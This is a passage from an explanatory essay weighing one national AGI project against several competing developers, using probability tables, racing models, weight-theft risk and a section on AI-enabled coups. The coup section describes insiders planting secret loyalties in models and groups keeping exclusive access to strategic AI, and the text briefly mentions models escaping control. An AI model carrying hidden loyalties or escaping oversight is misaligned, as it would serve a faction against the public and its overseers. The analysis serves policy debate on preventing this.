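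Competition can also change which model is best. When language models played Scattergories, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough players, Phi-3.5 did better because it could draw on a wider range of valid answers. A developer can therefore survive with a model that scores lower on a benchmark, so it has a reason not to copy the leader.

This incentive operates only where customers gain from being different, as advertisers and novelists do. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis gains nothing from an unusual one. The market may therefore produce AI systems that write different slogans long before it produces diagnostic systems that don't all make the same errors.

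### One national project or several developers

If having many developers brings less variety than it seems to, the case for having fewer is worth considering. The extreme version is a single national project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It would merge a country's leading developers, probably under government control. Its supporters expect it to end the domestic race, guard one set of model weights instead of several, and control copying.

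The safest number of developers depends on what a single careless or careful developer can do. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of handling a dangerous stage of development well.

| Developers | Chance that all handle it well | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | over 99.9% |

If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the middle column applies and a single project is best. The last column applies, and more developers are better, if one careful developer can protect everyone. That developer might find and share an alignment method, or prove through experiments that ordinary training produces models that seek power. Critics reply that a company could keep a valuable method secret and that rivals could dispute the experiments. Adding developers has less effect, good or bad, when their models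 are similar. If every developer relied on the same method, they would all succeed or fail together, and every figure in the table would be 80%.

At present, the last column seems to be the better guide for many problems. Developers have copied the practice of outside evaluation from each other, and no single model can yet do irreparable global damage without a lot of help. The middle column will matter more as models become capable of designing weapons or escaping control.

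The argument about racing has a similar weakness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose a country leads by 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, so its caution is 0.8. If merging its developers doubled the lead, it could be completely cautious. But a foreign government might see the merger as a military programme and respond with one of its own. If that cut the lead to 0.2 and raised enmity to 1, caution would fall to 0.2.

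Having several developers gives thieves more chances to steal a model's weights. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A single project's risk could hardly be higher, although every foreign intelligence service would concentrate on it and a successful thief would get the country's best model. Security is probably the strongest argument for centralization, but governments could also impose strict security on several companies without merging them.

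### AI-enabled coups

The strongest argument against a single project is that whoever controlled it might seize power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that do their work might not refuse. They describe three routes to a coup. The head of a state or company could openly demand that AI systems obey them personally. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into models that the army or government later uses. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the systems that are best at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

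A single project makes all three easier. Outsiders would have no comparable model to help them look for hidden loyalties or resist an attack, and staff who objected would have no rival project to join.

Defenders of centralization reply that private companies are no safeguard against a coup. They argue that a chief executive may answer to fewer people than a public agency does, that each additional developer gives another group of insiders the chance to plant a secret loyalty in a model, and that a government that controls the army could take over private companies anyway. These arguments show that having many developers doesn't prevent a coup. But a secret loyalty in one company's models is less dangerous to a country whose institutions use several companies' models, and a government that has to seize three companies gives more warning than one that already owns the only project.

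Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon illustrates the limits of both a divided market and a single state project. In a divided market, a company could say no to mass surveillance and gain customers by doing so. But the Pentagon could approach another developer, so the refusal protected citizens only as far as other developers were willing to refuse too. In a single state project, there would have been no company that could refuse.

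### Between one developer and many

A country could instead have a few frontier developers under shared rules, with many deployers building on their models. One reason to have only a few is that, in the table, going from one developer to two raises the chance that at least one is careful by 16 percentage points, while going from two to three adds only about 3. The chance that all are careful keeps falling by a similar amount with each added developer. Rules can slow that fall. If inspections raised each developer's chance of handling the dangerous stage well from 80% to 95%, three developers would all do so 86% of the time, more often than a single uninspected project. A single inspected project would do so 95% of the time, so the case for three depends on the danger of concentrated power and the value of a second attempt.

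With few developers, each bears more of any damage it causes, and inspectors have fewer places to visit. Even then, many deployers can adapt models to their users and compare suppliers. If courts, legislatures and opposition parties have access to models as strong as the executive's, no office has the best models to itself. Independent auditors would have to check all of these models for secret loyalties, preferably with tools that don't rely on the audited developer's own models.

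Under this arrangement, developers that meet to agree on safety could also agree on prices, so any exemption from competition law should cover only specific safety measures. Strict rules could also keep new developers off the approved list. Lighter rules for small firms would help newcomers, but in Polborn's model the least restricted product determines everyone's risk. It would make more sense to exempt small firms from the paperwork but hold every model with dangerous abilities to the same limits, regardless of its developer's revenue.

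Some measures would increase competition without adding a frontier developer. Governments could require developers to let users move their history and preferences to another assistant, which would make switching easier. Developers could publish the weights of older models once tests find no dangerous abilities, and many companies could then host and adapt those models. Testers would have to be cautious, because nobody can recall the weights after publication.

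National rules also do not end the international race. If three American developers agreed to slow down together, they would still have to consider Chinese developers outside the agreement. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted Amodei's call for a slower pace.
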